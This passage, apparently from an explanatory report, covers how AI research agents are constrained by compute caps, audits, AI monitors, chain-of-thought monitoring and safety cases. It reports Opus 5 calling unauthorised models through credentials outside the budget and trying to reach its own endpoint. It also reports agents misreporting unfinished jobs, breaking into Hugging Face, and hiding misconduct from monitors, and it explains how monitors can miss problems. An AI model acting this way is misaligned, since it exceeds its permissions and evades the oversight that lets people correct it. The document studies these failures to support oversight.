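A compute cap limits how many experiments an agent can run and how large they can be, but it does not make them better. Ning and colleagues gave a single agent and a team of specialists 200 trials each on the same task, with the same time limit per trial. The specialists reduced the model's error by 0.73% and the single agent by 0.52%, though each was run only once, so the difference could partly be luck. In RSI Arena, too, using more GPU-hours did not bring better results.

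A compute limit restricts the size of an experiment, whether or not the experiment is dangerous. It would stop an agent from training a very large successor, but a small run that removes a model's safeguards might fit easily within a limit meant for ordinary research. To control that kind of experiment, a developer has to rely on permissions or on someone monitoring the agent.

Even the protection against large successors weakens over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, 1,000 GPU-hours would be enough to reach a capability that had required 9,000. They also say that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019, the year of its release, and 2026. To keep a cap equally protective, a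 developer would have to keep lowering it.

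## What records and monitoring constrain

A compute limit doesn't distinguish dangerous small experiments from harmless ones, but someone who reads the code and training data often can. Code-based research leaves many more records than laboratory work, because nearly every step passes through software that can keep a copy.

### Records the agent does not write

In a chemistry laboratory, much of the record depends on the chemist. A balance may log a weight automatically, but the chemist has to write down which powder was on it and whether anyone left the flask open. A research agent also keeps notes, and they can be just as unreliable. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent sometimes wrote up results from jobs still waiting in the queue. However, the scheduler kept its own record of those jobs, which the agent's mistake did not affect.

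Meng and colleagues designed RSIGym's services to keep such records regardless of what the agent reports. For each training run, the training service keeps the data and any custom loss function (the formula for the error that training tries to reduce). The evaluation service keeps the full transcript and logs of every test, and the authorization service keeps an itemised ledger of costs.

These records can reveal unreported attempts, which would be harder to count in a chemistry lab, and so change how much confidence a result deserves. Suppose an agent reports that it tried three methods and that the best one raised the score by two points. If the service recorded 40 training runs, the reported result is the best of 40, and luck may explain much of the gain.

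Huang and colleagues relied on similar records in RSI Arena. When an agent nominated a checkpoint, it had to name the completed GPU job that had trained it and supply a record of the training data. The platform checked the record and the files, then copied the checkpoint to a separate registry. These outside records also outlasted the agents' memories. When an agent's input grew too long, the harness replaced it with a summary. Failures and updates forced further restarts, and the ten agents went through a total of 57 sessions.

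Even an outside record can mislead, as when Step 5 Preview's crashed jobs appeared as completed. A scheduler can record that a program ended without recording whether it trained anything.

### Auditing a finished run

RSIGym's agents had to produce their own training examples during the run, without using the test tasks or data derived from them. Permissions could not fully enforce this rule, because an agent allowed to submit training data can submit forbidden examples as well as legitimate ones. Meng and colleagues therefore conducted three audits after the runs.

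One audit looked for overlap between the training data and the test tasks by comparing sequences of 13 consecutive words or word fragments. A sentence of 20 words contains eight such sequences. If a training example shares one with a test task, somebody may have copied the text. The method takes little compute and works well for exact copies, but it could miss a paraphrased test question, because changing only the tenth word of that sentence would alter all eight sequences.

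Another audit checked where the submitted checkpoint came from. Without this check, an agent might get a high score by submitting a model someone else had trained. Finally, a language model judge reviewed the agent's submitted files and its trajectory, the full record of its actions and messages. The judge could in principle notice an agent rewriting test questions even if the rewritten versions shared no 13-grams with the originals.

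The audits work better together than separately, but the reliability of a clean result still depends on how often the judge misses a violation. The audits also come too late to prevent violations. That matters little if the worst outcome is a false score, which the researchers can throw out.

### A run stopped after six cents

Meng and colleagues also had a separate AI agent monitor each run in progress. The monitor read the research agent's trajectory, training runs, evaluation jobs and spending. In one run, it reported that Opus 5 was calling models through credentials that the budget did not cover. The researchers stopped the run and excluded it from their results. By then, the agent had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, and had not submitted a system.

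The breach was more serious than the price suggests. The experiment allowed only one outside model as a source of training data, but the agent had sent requests to about 14. If the run had continued, its result might not have been comparable with the others.

The cost ledger would probably not have revealed the problem, because these requests never went through the platform's services. An auditor who looked only at spending would have seen an agent well within its budget. The monitor also had the agent's trajectory, which included the actions that bypassed the services.

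A limit that relies on observation differs from one that the environment enforces. In RSIGym's offline run, Opus 5 tried to send an evaluation job to an endpoint of its own, and the network rules blocked it without anyone having to notice or decide anything. In the excluded run, the requests succeeded, so they were among the possible outcomes, O(E). Monitoring did not change that and only limited how long the agent could continue and what it could gain.

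Whether that is enough depends on the harm. Stopping after 15 requests was soon enough when the harm was six cents of model calls, but even one request can be too many if it sends private data to a stranger. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's container, as Huang and colleagues did, would have protected better against this breach. The monitor could, however, catch a problem the designers had not prevented, though one success is not enough to estimate how many others it would miss.

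### More activity than people can read

The ten agents in RSI Arena ran 5,391 GPU jobs in six days. A person who spent five minutes checking each job would need about 450 hours, or 11 weeks of full-time work. Huang and colleagues livestreamed the agents' actions and published a daily report. This made the experiment unusually open, but viewers could not have checked every job.

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do this reading. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer monitoring system for detecting misalignment, which here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, such as deception or unauthorized access. The table draws on two news accounts, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging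 Face*.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1. Reviewer | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2. Investigator | An AI agent reads the longer history and can run code in isolation to test the evidence |
| 3. Automated investigation | For sensitive work, software compares the transcript with network logs and other records before alerting a person |

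The early layers take little compute, and the later ones are more thorough. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, which gives an idea of what the probes miss. For example, if the reviewer found two problems in a random 500 of 10,000 unflagged samples, there would probably be about 40 in the full 10,000. Activity from frontier reinforcement learning and the internal use of Codex goes straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes.

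Using several layers of review can reduce the number of alerts people have to check. Suppose 10,000 transcripts include ten serious violations. A reviewer that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 109 flags, only nine of them genuine. If an investigator then dismisses 95 of the 100 false alarms and keeps every genuine case, people have to check 14 alerts instead of 109.

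False alarms are still a problem for OpenAI. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Most other alerts wait for working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. A research agent can run experiments all night, so this delay could matter.

When people do respond, they can be quick. When a model in training reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the behaviour from the July incident with its newer monitors and reported that they raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. No independent group has published a check of that replay, and it is easier for a company to detect an incident it already understands than a new one.

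Monitoring also uses compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its system adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If one budget covered both, 1,200 GPU-hours would allow 1,000 GPU-hours of monitored inference. For an agent that trains ordinary networks, the increase may be small. Running the agents' models made up only 9% of the cost of the *Athanor* campaign, so increasing that part by 20% would have added about 2% to the total. The increase would be larger for reinforcement learning on a model that uses tools, because that training involves much more inference.

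### Accurate records of a weak result

A monitor can identify a forbidden command much more easily than a badly chosen experiment. For example, when Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself in RSIGym, it chose its final version after a gain on six tasks that was only about as large as one task going from complete failure to complete success. That gain disappeared on the full set of tasks. The agent also cancelled a full evaluation of another candidate.

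The agent could have produced that run's result without breaking a rule or misreporting a number. An auditor could have confirmed that the data, checkpoint and scores were genuine, and the improvement would still have been illusory. Finding the mistake required judging how much six tasks can show, then running a larger test.

Service-side records make such judgements easier. An auditor can see how many versions the agent tried and can repeat an evaluation with more tasks. But more results require more checking, and the records do not show which experiments the agent should have run instead. For example, complete records would not have made the two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues acceptable.

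### Evidence from the model's reasoning

Commands show what an agent did, but often not why. Suppose an agent deletes three of 50 results before calculating an average. The command is the same whether the agent found a hardware fault in those three runs or noticed that they undermined its conclusion. Its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, may reveal the actual reason.

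OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how useful an agent's written reasoning is to a monitor. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict features of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated. In some of the study's 13 evaluations, the researchers changed one thing in the agent's environment and tested whether a monitor could work out why the agent's behaviour had changed. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

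Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore gain some monitorability by running a smaller model for longer instead of a larger one briefly. The smaller model can reach similar performance, but it uses more compute, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Monitorability did not decline much across two large reinforcement learning runs, but two is a small sample, and larger runs might have a different effect, according to the study.

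Those results describe models from 2025. OpenAI has since said that some advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have more control over what their reasoning text reveals, according to Diario TI. Finding nothing suspicious in that text is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it used to be. Records of jobs and data are less affected, because a scheduler's record of a training run does not depend on what the model wrote about it.

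Developers can also damage this evidence. If training reduces a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI saw this effect in earlier work. It now leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in the training data. This avoids training the model to hide misconduct from the monitor, but training can still reinforce misconduct that earned a high score, so somebody has to fix the task that rewarded it.

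### Permission to continue

Monitoring restricts an agent more firmly when a warning sign can end its permission to work. In the RSIGym formula, the permissions P are fixed before the run begins, but OpenAI has been moving towards making permission to continue depend on what has happened so far.

In July 2026, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, about problems with an unreleased model that it had deployed internally. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the company had taken down a "well loved" system for further testing, even though this slowed its own progress somewhat. Mowshowitz thought this was the right decision but warned against repeatedly patching the latest problem. His warning also applies to monitoring, because once a developer has corrected everything its monitors flagged,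 a lack of new flags may mean that the model behaves well or that the monitors don't detect the remaining problems.

Help Net Security reports that by August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert was for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. At the end of October, it was still working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert in that time.

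Pausing an experiment loses relatively little when the experiment is code. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint, whereas a biologist who stops tending a cell culture may lose it. Half an hour's pause on 1,000 GPUs would waste 500 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at *Athanor*'s price. That is a small amount for one false alarm, but frequent ones would soon add up. Code also runs quickly, so a program can do a great deal in the hour that the two deadlines allow.

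OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, during training. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

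A Chinese news report by 卜淑情, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the main conditions:

- The case has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
- A priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time pauses the training run automatically.
- Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
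- OpenAI keeps tamper-proof records of the agents' interactions, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts they would be enough but considers them a large improvement if the company fully carries them out. The veto restores a check that automation had removed, since a senior reviewer, unlike Slurm, can refuse a run because of its purpose. However, the reviewer works for the company that wants the model, so the veto depends on that person's willingness to delay the model.

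OpenAI extended the principle in November 2026, when it announced that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to public release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) treats monitoring as one source of evidence alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

That month, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reported that OpenAI had proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds none would cross without showing adequate safeguards. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass. Shared rules would at least reduce the competitive disadvantage a company faces when it pauses alone.

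These conditions suit a few large training runs better than the thousands of small ones a research agent may start. The jobs in RSI Arena averaged 1.3 GPU-hours each, and nobody could reasonably write a safety case and a dissent report for every one. A developer could instead approve certain kinds of experiment in advance and have the monitor pause any other job.
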